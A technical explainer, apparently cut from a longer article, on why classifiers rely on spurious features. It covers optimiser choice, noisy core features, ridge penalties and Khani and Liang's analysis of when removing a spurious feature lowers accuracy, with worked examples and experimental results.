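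In their explanation, a network first predicts by the spurious feature and gets the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes highly confident in these wrong predictions. If all outputs grow by a factor k, the loss on exceptions grows in proportion to k, while the loss on majority points shrinks exponentially. The few exceptions then dominate the gradient and push the network away from the spurious feature.

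The four-point dataset shows the beginning of this process. With the logistic loss, p = 0.9, B = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the spurious contribution from 0 to 4, far above the level at which it would settle. The exceptions, a tenth of the data, then account for about 86% of the total push in the second step. For a linear classifier, this changes the path but not the final direction, as long as training converges. In a network, a different path can end at a different solution, so the effect of the learning rate is better described as changing which solution training favors than as speeding up convergence.

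The evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational. Across datasets, networks did better on unbiased test data when exceptions had accounted for a larger share of the loss at some point in training. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a complete explanation.

They also found evidence against a competing idea from Puli and colleagues, who had suggested that large learning rates help by keeping a network away from the max-margin solution and giving it more uniform margins. If so, the losses on majority points and exceptions should be more similar at large rates. On a dataset of paired digits, they were much less similar. The average majority loss was about 1% of the average loss on exceptions at a small learning rate, and less than 0.001% at a large one.

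### Adam, Muon and plain gradient descent

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Without averaging over past steps, it reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss.

By our own calculation, sign descent removes the logarithmic delay on the four-point dataset. With B = 1, both weights first grow at the same speed. The spurious weight stops near ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), as before, because its gradient changes sign there. The core weight keeps growing at full speed because its steps no longer shrink with the gradient. The ratio of spurious to core weight therefore falls as 1/t instead of 1/ln t. For p = 0.9, it reaches 0.01 at t = 110, compared with about t = 10⁴⁸ for plain gradient descent.

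In practice, Adam would eventually lose this advantage because its stability constant, usually 10⁻⁸, limits how far it can enlarge small gradients. In this example, the gradient falls to the size of that constant when the ratio is about 0.06, and progress becomes logarithmic again.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam and gradient descent can lead to different solutions. Their theoretical data have one class in a single cluster and the other in two, so the best boundary is bent. They prove that a two-layer network trained with gradient descent learns a straight boundary, using only one of the two informative dimensions, while the same network trained with sign descent uses both. Slow convergence does not explain this difference, because the theorems use a linear loss, whose gradients do not shrink as margins grow, and the results hold in the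 limit of infinite training. However, neither dimension is spurious.

Vasudeva and colleagues' evidence on spurious features comes from experiments, in which Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on six datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a network trained with Adam may have made more training progress in the same number of steps.

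Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the updates more than Adam does. It makes all the nonzero singular values of each layer's update matrix roughly equal, so no single direction dominates. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares optimisers on images that pair a CIFAR photograph, the core feature, with a handwritten digit, the spurious one. Muon, Adam and the related method Shampoo learned the core feature much better than stochastic gradient descent, which relied on the digit.

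Which optimiser does better can depend on how strong the spurious feature is. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the digit. They then compared the best accuracy each optimiser reached during training on test images without the pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was more intense.

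Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the order in which the optimisers learn features. Gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. Muon learns both at about the same rate. Which optimiser relies less on a spurious feature therefore depends on how strong that feature is compared with the core one. Because the pixel matched the label on every training image, there were no exceptions to correct the network later, so the experiment shows which feature the network learns to use rather than how slowly it converges.

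## Noisy core features: when the most accurate predictor uses the spurious feature

Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain a case where a classifier that used only the core feature would make no errors. If the core feature is noisy, any classifier that uses only that feature will make some errors. Suppose a photographer took the animal pictures at dusk, so the shapes are often hard to make out. A blurred animal on grass is more likely to be a cow than a camel. As long as new pictures come from the same places, the most accurate predictor uses both the shape and the background.

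As before, this predictor makes most of its mistakes on cows on sand. But here the training procedure worked as intended, and the problem is in the data.

### Weighting two noisy features

Suppose both labels are equally common. Given the label y, the core value x_c and the spurious value x_s are independent and normally distributed with mean y and standard deviations σ_c and σ_s.

The most accurate prediction is the label that makes the observed values more likely. For the core value, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between y = +1 and y = −1 is

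((x_c + 1)² − (x_c − 1)²)/(2σ_c²) = 2x_c/σ_c².

The spurious value adds 2x_s/σ_s² in the same way, so the best rule predicts the sign of

x_c/σ_c² + x_s/σ_s².

Each feature's weight is the inverse of its variance. The appendix by Nagarajan and colleagues gives the inverse of the standard deviation instead, which would be correct if each feature had first been divided by its standard deviation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses features scaled this way, with variance 1 and different means, so the optimal weights are proportional to the means.

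With σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 2, the most accurate rule is the sign of x_c + x_s/4. Multiplied by the label, this score has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1.25, so the rule is correct 86.8% of the time. The core feature alone gives an accuracy of 84.1%. If the correlation reverses, so that x_s is centred on −y, the mean falls to 0.75 and the accuracy of the two-feature rule falls to 74.9%. Removing the spurious feature therefore lowers accuracy by 2.7 points before the shift and raises it by 9.2 points after it. If the correlation reverses for only some future cases, keeping the feature gives higher overall accuracy only when the correlation holds for more than about 77% of them.

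The table shows what happens as the core noise shrinks, with σ_s still at 2.

| σ_c | Spurious weight divided by core weight | Accuracy, core feature alone | Accuracy, both features | Accuracy, both features after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.25 | 1/64 | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.995% |

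The ratio of the weights is σ_c²/σ_s², which goes to zero with the core noise.

We can also add core noise to the four-point dataset with correlation level p. The score that minimizes the exponential loss is then x_c/σ_c² plus ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) if the spurious value is positive, or minus that amount if it is negative. When the core value was exact, gradient descent converged to the same spurious contribution, but the core weight kept growing. With noise, the core weight stops at 1/σ_c², because some points have a core value on the wrong side of zero and a larger weight would increase their loss.

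For σ_c = 1 and p = 0.9, this predictor gets 98.2% of majority points right but only 46.1% of minority points. A predictor that used only the core feature would get 84.1% of each group right. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) extends the analysis to linear classifiers whose features have many coordinates. The best classifier ignores the spurious feature at p = 0.5 and relies on it more as p rises, at least until p is very close to 1.

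Noise makes the most accurate predictor use the spurious feature only if that feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Suppose every shape is perfectly visible, but annotators mislabel one animal in ten at random, regardless of the background. Once the shape is known, the background adds no information about the recorded label, so the best predictor ignores it. Puli and colleagues note that the core feature need not determine the label, as long as the label is independent of everything else given the core feature.

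### Shrinkage in regression

Measurement noise has a similar effect when the target is a number. Suppose y equals βz plus a constant, but we observe only x = z + u, where u is independent noise with mean zero. With unlimited data, least squares gives the slope

β·Var(z)/(Var(z) + Var(u)).

The noise increases the variance of x but not its covariance with y, so the slope on x shrinks. Another feature that correlates with z then gets some of the weight, even if it has no effect of its own on y.

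In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) work this out for a feature g that marks which of two groups a person belongs to. In their example, y = z and the noise has variance 1. Two thirds of people are in a green group, where z has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the rest are in an orange group, where z has mean 4 and variance 1. (The paper states the proportions the other way round, but its results match the proportions given here.) A regression on x alone has a slope of 0.73. On average, its predictions are 0.55 too low for the orange group and 0.27 too high for the green group.

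Adding g removes these average errors. The slope on x now depends on the variance of z within the groups, which averages 2/3, so it falls to (2/3)/(2/3 + 1) = 0.4. The weight on g is the missing part of the slope times the difference between the group means:

(1 − 0.4) × (4 − 1) = 1.8.

Two people with the same true z but different groups therefore get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average, although group membership has no effect on y.

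Khani and Liang then added noise to three real datasets, which cover crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school students' grades. They did not add noise to the group feature, which was race or sex. As the other features became noisier, the group feature's weight rose wherever the groups had different averages. It did not rise for sex in the law school data, where men and women had similar averages. Because the true relation need not be linear, these datasets do not meet the theory's assumptions, and the experiments support the direction of the effect more than the exact formula.

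### What networks learn when both features are noisy

A network also has to learn its features, and noise affects which ones it learns. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, study a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. The target equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_c², and the spurious feature equals the target plus noise of variance η_s². The training loss is lowest when the core signal gets a share

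η_s²/(η_c² + η_s²)

of the weight and the spurious feature gets the rest. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the shares are 80% and 20%, the same ratio as in the classification example.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained on spuriously correlated data still learn the core features well, and that retraining only the last layer on data without the correlation is enough to recover them. Ye and colleagues show that the success of retraining depends on how noisy each feature is. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining is eventually at most (1 + η_c²/η_s²) times the lowest possible error. If the core noise is much larger, the error stays far above that minimum. Each learned feature is then mostly spurious, so scaling up its small core part also scales up the spurious part, which is pure noise once the correlation is gone.

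Researchers tested the effect of feature noise on images that pair a car or truck, the core feature, with a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. They flipped between 0 and 20% of the labels for each feature and compared a network before and after training, retraining the last layer both times. Training improved accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was lower than the spurious noise. As the core noise grew relative to the spurious noise, the gain became a loss of up to 12 points.

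On Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images (the exceptions), training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without added noise but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped. The second result is an extreme case because of how the labels were flipped. Half of the flips were made on majority images and half on exceptions, to keep the share of disagreements at 5%. At 10% noise, this flipped the label of every exception, so every waterbird on land was labelled "landbird", and the background predicted the training labels better than the bird did.

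The method that gives the paper its name selects some features of a pretrained network without using the labels, freezes them, and trains the rest as usual. With 10% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training, again after retraining the last layer.

Noise also makes text classifiers rely more on spurious features. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a small language model in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They created spurious features in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, for example by inserting words that usually matched the label. As they flipped more labels, probes trained in the ordinary way relied more on the spurious feature and became less accurate when its correlation with the label was reversed.

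They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises features whose relation to the label differs between parts of the training data. In one task, telling thrillers from romances, ordinary training reached 81.2% accuracy before the reversal and 14.7% after it, while invariant risk minimisation reached 79.0% and 72.8%. Across nine tasks, invariant risk minimisation was between 2.2 and 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training before the reversal and between 6.9 and 58.1 points more accurate after it. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the Gaussian example, although part of the lower accuracy before the reversal may come from the method rather than from the loss of the spurious feature.

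In another test, the spurious feature was gender, which is naturally associated with profession in short biographies. After this association was reversed, a classifier trained in the ordinary way was 28.3% accurate on the five pairs of professions closest in meaning, such as physician and nurse, and 58.4% accurate on the five most distant pairs. The classifier apparently relied more on gender when the rest of the text distinguished the professions less clearly.

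### What more data can and cannot change

When the core feature is noisy, the training distribution itself determines the weight on the spurious feature. More examples from the same source only make the estimate of that weight more precise, and longer training only brings the classifier closer to it. By contrast, more data can reduce geometric skew and memorisation, and longer training can reduce statistical skew.

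Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the link between ice cream sales and pool deaths was statistically significant in 92% of cases after controlling for the ratings. Larger samples make such false discoveries more common, because the leftover correlation is present in the measured data.

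Adding data from a different distribution helps. Khani and Liang consider a population in which the two groups' averages become equal. If the training set consists of one old batch and K new ones, the unwarranted difference between the groups' predictions falls roughly as 1/(K + 1), so nine new batches would leave about a tenth of it.

Choosing the weight penalty on held-out data from the training distribution does not remove the reliance on the spurious feature either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ridge regression (least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖²). It proves that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where increasing it would make the model learn more of the spurious correlation. A ridge penalty has the same average effect as adding noise of variance λ to every input, so a fixed penalty can produce a permanent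 spurious weight even when the core feature is exact.

### Is the shape of a bird fully predictive?

Ye and colleagues, like Puli and colleagues, treat the bird's body in Waterbirds as fully predictive of the label, and they put the core noise in the original data at 0%. That may well be true of the birds themselves, but a classifier only has the information that the photograph and the network's representation preserve. If the bird is small or half hidden, that information may not be enough to determine the label.

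Separating the training set is weak evidence that the core features are free of noise, because with enough noise coordinates a classifier can separate any training set. A better test is to train on data in which the background is unrelated to the label and measure the error on new images. Ye and colleagues retrained the last layer on such data, without flipped labels, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.0% on Waterbirds. The remaining 5% is only a rough upper limit on the core noise, since some of those errors may come from too little retraining data.

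Even that much noise could matter. In the Gaussian model with p = 0.95, the correlation level of Waterbirds, the best predictor misclassifies about 23% of exceptions when the core feature has an error rate of 5%, and 4.5% when the error rate is 1%. Puli and colleagues report a worst-group error of about 29% for ordinary training on Waterbirds. Noise in the representation could account for much of this failure, even if every photograph shows the bird clearly enough for a person to identify it. The calculation is rough because it ignores the unequal sizes of the two classes and treats the upper limit as the true error rate.

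Experts could test the photographs by labelling the birds with the background hidden. If they disagreed, that would suggest the core feature does not fully predict the label. Puli and colleagues raise this possibility for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which some labels are ambiguous.

Another approach is to enlarge the training set while keeping the correlation level fixed. If reliance on the background plateaus above zero, noise is a likely cause. But a fixed weight penalty would produce the same result, and a statistical skew fades so slowly that it can look like a plateau. Wang and Wang varied the correlation level instead, and their Gaussian model closely matched the change in test accuracy on Waterbirds. This is consistent with a noisy representation, but a geometric skew also shrinks as exceptions become more common, so the match does not identify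 the cause.

The most direct test is to compare images with the same core value and check whether the background still predicts the label. As the ice cream example shows, if the test uses an imperfect measure of shape, the background will seem to matter even when the true shape determines the label. But the background does provide extra information to a classifier that has only the imperfect measure.

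## When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy although the core features are exact

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than dimensions in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In their setting, the spurious feature is an exact function of the core features, so removing it takes away no information. When the core features are noisy, removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy because it carries information that they lack.

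In Khani and Liang's setting, removing the spurious feature lowers accuracy because the training data lack variety. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog separates this cause from two others, since each needs a different remedy. If the core features are noisy, collecting better ones, such as sharper images, helps. If the removal damages the core features, a more careful method of removal helps. In one picture, for example, erasing signs of a person's gender also damaged the weights and bar that identified the sport.

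The label y here can be any number, and the model has to fit every training label exactly, whereas a max-margin classifier only needs margins of at least 1. The two problems have the same solution if the labels are +1 and −1 and every training point is a support vector. Many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, converges to the one with the smallest norm.

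### One training example

Suppose the core features are z₁ and z₂. The label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + a·z₂ for some number a. The training set is a single example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1.

The core model uses only z₁ and z₂. The smallest-norm weights that fit the example are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, with a squared norm of 4. The full model can also use s, which equals z₁ on this example, so it puts a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, which lowers the squared norm to 2.

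On a new example, the full model predicts

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + a·z₂.

The full model has in effect learned a weight of a on z₂, although z₂ was zero in training. The true weight is 2. The core model's weight is off by 2 and the full model's by |a − 2|. Removing s therefore raises the error if a is between 0 and 4 and lowers it if a is outside that range. At a = 2, the full model happens to be exactly right. At a = −2, its error on z₂ is twice the core model's.

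The training example provides no evidence for either weight on z₂. The core model's weight is zero only because minimum-norm fitting sets it to zero by default, and including the spurious feature changes that default.

### The weight on the spurious feature

In general, the label is y = θ·z and the spurious feature is s = β·z, where z is the vector of core features. A direction is seen if it is a combination of training examples, and unseen if it is orthogonal to all of them. Each weight vector splits accordingly, as θ = θ_seen + θ_unseen and β = β_seen + β_unseen. Only the seen parts affect the training data, so the core model learns θ_seen.

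If the full model puts weight w on s, its core weights have to supply the remaining y − ws on every training example. The shortest core weights that do this are θ_seen − wβ_seen, so the total squared norm is

‖θ_seen − wβ_seen‖² + w².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (θ_seen·β_seen)/(1 + ‖β_seen‖²).

The spurious feature therefore gets some weight whenever θ and β are correlated in the seen directions. Substituting β·z for s shows that the full model makes the same predictions as a model with core weights

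θ_seen + wβ_unseen.

Both models are exactly right in the seen directions. In the unseen directions, the true weight is θ_unseen, but the core model has a weight of zero and the full model has wβ_unseen.

Whether removing s helps can depend on its units. In the one-example case, multiplying every value of s by k changes the full model's effective weight on z₂ from a to 2ak²/(1 + k²). With a = 3, this weight is 3 at the original scale and 5.4 at k = 3. The true weight is 2, so removing s raises the error at the original scale and lowers it at k = 3.

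More data can make removing s harmless without reducing the weight on it. If a = 1 and we add a second training example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, both models predict every label exactly, but w, the weight on s, rises from 1 to 4/3. The full model still divides its weight between s and the core features because that gives a smaller norm.

### When removal raises the error

For a new example, let t = θ_unseen·z be the part of the label that the core model misses, and let u = β_unseen·z be the part of the spurious feature that comes from unseen directions. The core model's mean squared error is the average of t², and the full model's is the average of (t − wu)². The full model has the smaller error if w lies between zero and twice the slope

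(average of tu)/(average of u²).

This is the least-squares slope for predicting t from u. In the one-example case, t = 2z₂ and u = a·z₂, so the slope is 2/a. Since w = 1, the condition is again that a lies between 0 and 4.

Khani and Liang's main result, Proposition 1, is that removing the spurious feature raises the error if two conditions hold. The label and the spurious feature must be related in the same direction in unseen data as in training, and the feature's weight w must be less than twice the best value for the unseen data. Both conditions depend on the test distribution, so removing the same feature can help one group and hurt another.

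Their example of this has three core features, with θ = (2, 2, 2), β = (1, 2, −2) and a single training example, (1, 0, 0). The full model's effective weights are (2, 2, −2) and the core model's are (2, 0, 0). The full model is exactly right about the second feature but further off on the third. If these two features are uncorrelated and have mean zero in some group, removing s raises that group's error only if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the third. (The condition printed in the paper has the coefficients in the wrong places.)

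### Disjoint features and balanced data

Removing the spurious feature does not always help, even if the label and the spurious feature depend on different core features. In our own counterexample, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₂ + z₄, and the only training example is (1, 1, 0, 0), so y and s are both 1. The core model puts a weight of ½ on each of z₁ and z₂, while the full model puts ⅓ on each of z₁, z₂ and s.

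| New example | Label | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | ⅓ |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −⅓ |

Removing s raises the error on the first example and lowers it on the second. The effect depends on whether z₃ and z₄ vary together in the test data, which cannot be determined from the training set.

Khani and Liang prove that for almost any θ and β, with at least four dimensions and few enough training examples, there is a training set and a pair of test sets such that removing the spurious feature raises accuracy on one test set and lowers it on the other. The exception is a spurious feature proportional to the label, whose removal never lowers the error. With disjoint features, removal does not raise the error if the test features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that case θ·β = 0, so any positive relation between θ and β in the seen directions comes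 with an equal negative one in the unseen directions.

Balancing the dataset, so that the label and the spurious feature are statistically independent, does not guarantee that removal helps either, because w depends on how the core features are arranged as well as on the values of y and s. Suppose there are four training examples with orthogonal core vectors z, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1. Each example then contributes ys/‖z‖² to the numerator of w. If the core vectors have a squared length of 1 where y and s agree and 4 where they disagree, then w = 0.43. Examples with shorter core vectors count for more because they take larger weights to fit, much as in a geometric skew.

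For any lists of labels and spurious values that are not proportional, Khani and Liang construct core features for a training set and two test sets that all share these lists. Removing the spurious feature helps on one test set and hurts on the other. In one of their examples, the spurious feature s is 1 for every data point, while the labels are 1 and 0 in both the training and test data. s still gets a weight of ⅓, and the mean squared error on the test data is 0.94 with it and 0.5 without it.

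These proofs use core features chosen so that removing the spurious feature lowers accuracy. They show that the relation between the label and the spurious feature is not enough to guarantee that removal is harmless, but they do not show how often removal lowers accuracy in practice.

### Removing one of several spurious features

When two spurious features resemble each other in the training data, a minimum-norm model divides weight between them. Removing one then increases the weight on the other. If G is the inner product of their seen parts, the weight on the first is

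w₁ = (θ_seen·β₁,seen − w₂G)/(1 + ‖β₁,seen‖²).

Removing the second feature sets w₂ to zero, which raises w₁ if w₂ and G are both positive and lowers w₁ if G is negative.

In Khani and Liang's example, θ = (2, 2, 2), β₁ = (1, −3, 0) and β₂ = (1, 0, −3), and the training example is again (1, 0, 0). With both spurious features, each gets a weight of ⅔, and the effective core weights are (2, −2, −2). Removing the second spurious feature raises the first one's weight to 1 and changes the effective core weights to (2, −3, 0). This lowers the error for groups that vary mainly in the third core feature but raises it for groups that vary mainly in the second.

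In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) observed a similar effect in image classifiers, where reducing reliance on one spurious feature increased reliance on others. Alavi shows that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy for some groups even if the remaining weights keep the same proportions. When every spurious feature matches the label in training, each feature contributes to the max-margin classifier's margins in proportion to its squared size, as before. Suppose the squared sizes are 4 for the core feature and 5 and 2 for the spurious ones. A point with only the larger spurious feature reversed has a margin proportional to 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. Removing the smaller spurious feature changes this to 4 − 5 = −1, so the classifier misclassifies the point.

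The smaller feature had been compensating for the reversal of the larger one. Alavi proves that removing a spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, because it always helps points on which all the spurious features are reversed.

The same thing happened with a network trained on bird photographs in which the background and a watermark both usually matched the label. Removing the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark did not match the label. Removing its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background did not match. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing reliance on the background, 85.8% after removing reliance on the watermark, and 98.2% after removing both.

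### Deliberate changes and self-training

The full model can have a lower error than the core model only while s keeps its relation to the core features. Khani and Liang also consider an adversary who can change s but not z. If the length of z is at most γ, s can naturally take values between −γ‖β‖ and γ‖β‖, and they let the adversary choose any value in this range.

One available choice is s = β_seen·z. The full model's prediction is then

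(θ_seen − wβ_seen)·z + w(β_seen·z) = θ_seen·z,

which is exactly the core model's prediction. The adversary can therefore always make the full model's error at least as large as the core model's. If w is not zero, another value of s is almost always worse still.

Robust self-training can produce a model that keeps the full model's predictions without using s as an input. The full model first labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, which has only the core features, then fits both the true labels and the generated ones. With enough varied unlabelled examples, the second model learns the weights θ_seen + wβ_unseen, which are 2 and a in the one-example case.

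The new model makes the same predictions as the full model, but changing s no longer affects it. This helps only where the full model was already better. At a = −2, self-training reproduces the full model's larger error.

A theorem in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) covers new data in which the spurious feature s is no longer related to the label once the core features are known. On such data, averaging a trained predictor over s, separately for each value of the core features, always lowers the squared error if the predictor relied on s. This doesn't contradict Khani and Liang, who refit the model without s instead of averaging over it. In their setting, the core features determine s, so averaging leaves the full model's predictions unchanged. Refitting without s changes the weights in the unseen directions, which can raise the error.

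### Photographs, digits and comments

Khani and Liang tested whether similar effects occur outside their theory, in classification and with neural networks. For CelebA, the task was to predict whether a celebrity wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they wear earrings. People with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. A two-layer network received the photograph's pixels, and the full model also received the earrings variable. Khani and Liang used 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled photographs and averaged the results of 50 runs.

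| Group | Share of people | Full model | Core model | Full model, worst value of earrings variable | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% | 85.2% |

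Removing the variable lowered overall accuracy by one point. Within groups, accuracy rose by about 26 points for people with earrings only and fell by about 11 for people with both. Self-training recovered 0.7 of the lost point.

Self-training also kept almost all of the improvement for people with earrings only. The linear theory does not explain this, because it predicts that self-training will reproduce the full model's accuracy in every group.

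When Khani and Liang gave the network hair colour as a second spurious feature, its accuracy on people with earrings only was 37.0%. Removing hair colour lowered it to 33.3%. Changing the earrings variable also did slightly more damage after the removal, as the theory predicts for similar spurious features.

In the second dataset, each input consisted of two handwritten digits side by side, and the task was to identify the left one. The right digit matched the left in 90% of cases, and the full model also received the right digit's label. Removing this label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% where the digits matched, and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% where they differed. Self-training restored overall accuracy to 92.7% but lowered accuracy on differing digits to 56.7%, closer to what the theory predicts.

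The difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew. This supports Khani and Liang's explanation, since noise in the core features would leave a difference at any training set size. On CelebA, noise could also contribute, because the earrings variable may help when the lipstick is hard to see.

In both image datasets, the core model's input still included the spurious feature, either the earrings in the photograph or the right digit. The experiments therefore removed only a convenient extra variable, not all information about the feature. The test with the worst value also changed only that variable.

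The third dataset contained comments from Wikipedia discussions that people had labelled as toxic or not. Khani and Liang used 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", as the spurious features and trained a logistic regression on word frequencies from 500 labelled comments. For the core model, they replaced the terms with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the largest gap in accuracy between identity terms also fell, from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic ones. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

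Self-training raised overall accuracy on the comments to only 89.6%. Khani and Liang found that some comments were toxic only in combination with particular identity terms, and that some labels reflected the annotators' biases. Part of the accuracy loss therefore occurred because the core features lacked information that self-training cannot supply.

### How a ridge penalty creates a spurious weight

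In Khani and Liang's setup, the spurious feature is an exact function of the core features, so even unlimited data do not determine how the model divides weight between them. Bombari and Mondelli study linear regression in which the spurious feature also varies independently of the core features. The label is a linear function of the core features plus random noise unrelated to the spurious feature, so the best predictor ignores that feature.

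One way to measure a model's reliance on the spurious feature is to combine parts of different examples. For instance, the blue background from a picture of a boat can be combined with the foreground of an unrelated picture, such as a truck. The measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output for the combined picture and the label of the picture that supplied the background. It is zero if the model ignores backgrounds. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on the combined pictures is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so a C of 0.6 means an error of at least 0.4.

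With more examples than dimensions and no weight penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise. A ridge penalty λ makes it positive. For large datasets, C is close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where θ now contains the true weights on all features (zero on the spurious ones), Σ is the covariance matrix of all features, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty τ is larger than λ because the sample is finite. With n training examples, it solves

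1 − λ/τ = (1/n)·tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

With one core feature and one spurious feature, both of variance 1 and with correlation α, and a true core weight of 1, the formula becomes

C = α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²).

The table shows the result for α = 0.8.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
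| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

A small penalty shrinks the core weight and moves some of it to the spurious feature, because two moderate weights have a smaller squared norm than one large weight. Under a large penalty, C falls again, only because all the weights are small. The spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight, and only this ratio matters in classification. A low C therefore doesn't show that a heavily penalised classifier ignores the spurious feature.

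C also depends on the covariance of the features. Doubling the size of the spurious feature raises C at τ = 0.6 from 0.20 to 0.32. Bombari and Mondelli prove an upper bound on C that increases with the largest variance of the spurious features in any direction. The bound decreases as more of the spurious features' variance becomes independent of the core features. C fell when they evened out the variance of the background across directions (whitening) in photographs of boats and trucks.

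A small penalty lowers the test loss by reducing the effect of label noise, even as C rises, so the penalty with the lowest test loss still leaves some weight on the spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli's proof assumes that the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and that there are enough examples per dimension. At a fixed penalty, spurious features that are easier to learn produced a higher C and a lower test loss, as long as the test data had the same correlation as the training data.

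Very wide models can behave as if they had a penalty even when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Its predictions approach those of ridge regression, with an effective penalty that depends on the shape of the activation function. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 20,000 random features, the tanh activation acted like a penalty of about 0.05 and produced a clearly positive C, while an almost linear activation acted like a penalty of about 0.005 and produced a C close to zero.

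*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that a ridge penalty can also reduce reliance on spurious features, in this case for linear probes on language models. Its spurious features are directions in the model's activations that correlate with the target in the sample, even if only by chance, but do not cause the behaviour of interest. Without a penalty, the weight on a direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. For a chance correlation in a sample of n, this weight is typically proportional to 1/(σ√n), where σ is the direction's standard deviation, so a small σ makes the weight very large. A ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor away from zero. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights that chance correlations give to low-variance directions, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's setting it adds weight to a high-variance feature whose correlation with the label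 is real.

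## Corrections aimed at each mechanism

If a classifier uses a spurious feature for one reason, a correction that removes that reason should reduce the spurious weight, while a correction for a different reason should not. We can check this on the two-dimensional example with m = 5 and B = 2, where a geometric skew makes the max-margin classifier misclassify a typical cow on sand (core distance 1).

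### Reweighting the exceptions

A common correction is to give the exceptions more weight in the training loss or to add copies of them, which changes the average loss in the same way. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend this to counter statistical skew. In the four-point dataset, giving the majority and the exceptions equal total weight is equivalent to setting p to 0.5, so the classifier's weight on the spurious feature stays at zero throughout training.

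Reweighting does not change the max-margin classifier, however. With the exponential loss, a point with weight k contributes

k·e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln k)),

so the weight acts like a fixed reduction of the point's margin by ln k. Even a weight of 1,000 is equivalent to only 6.9 units of margin, and on separable data all margins eventually grow far beyond that.

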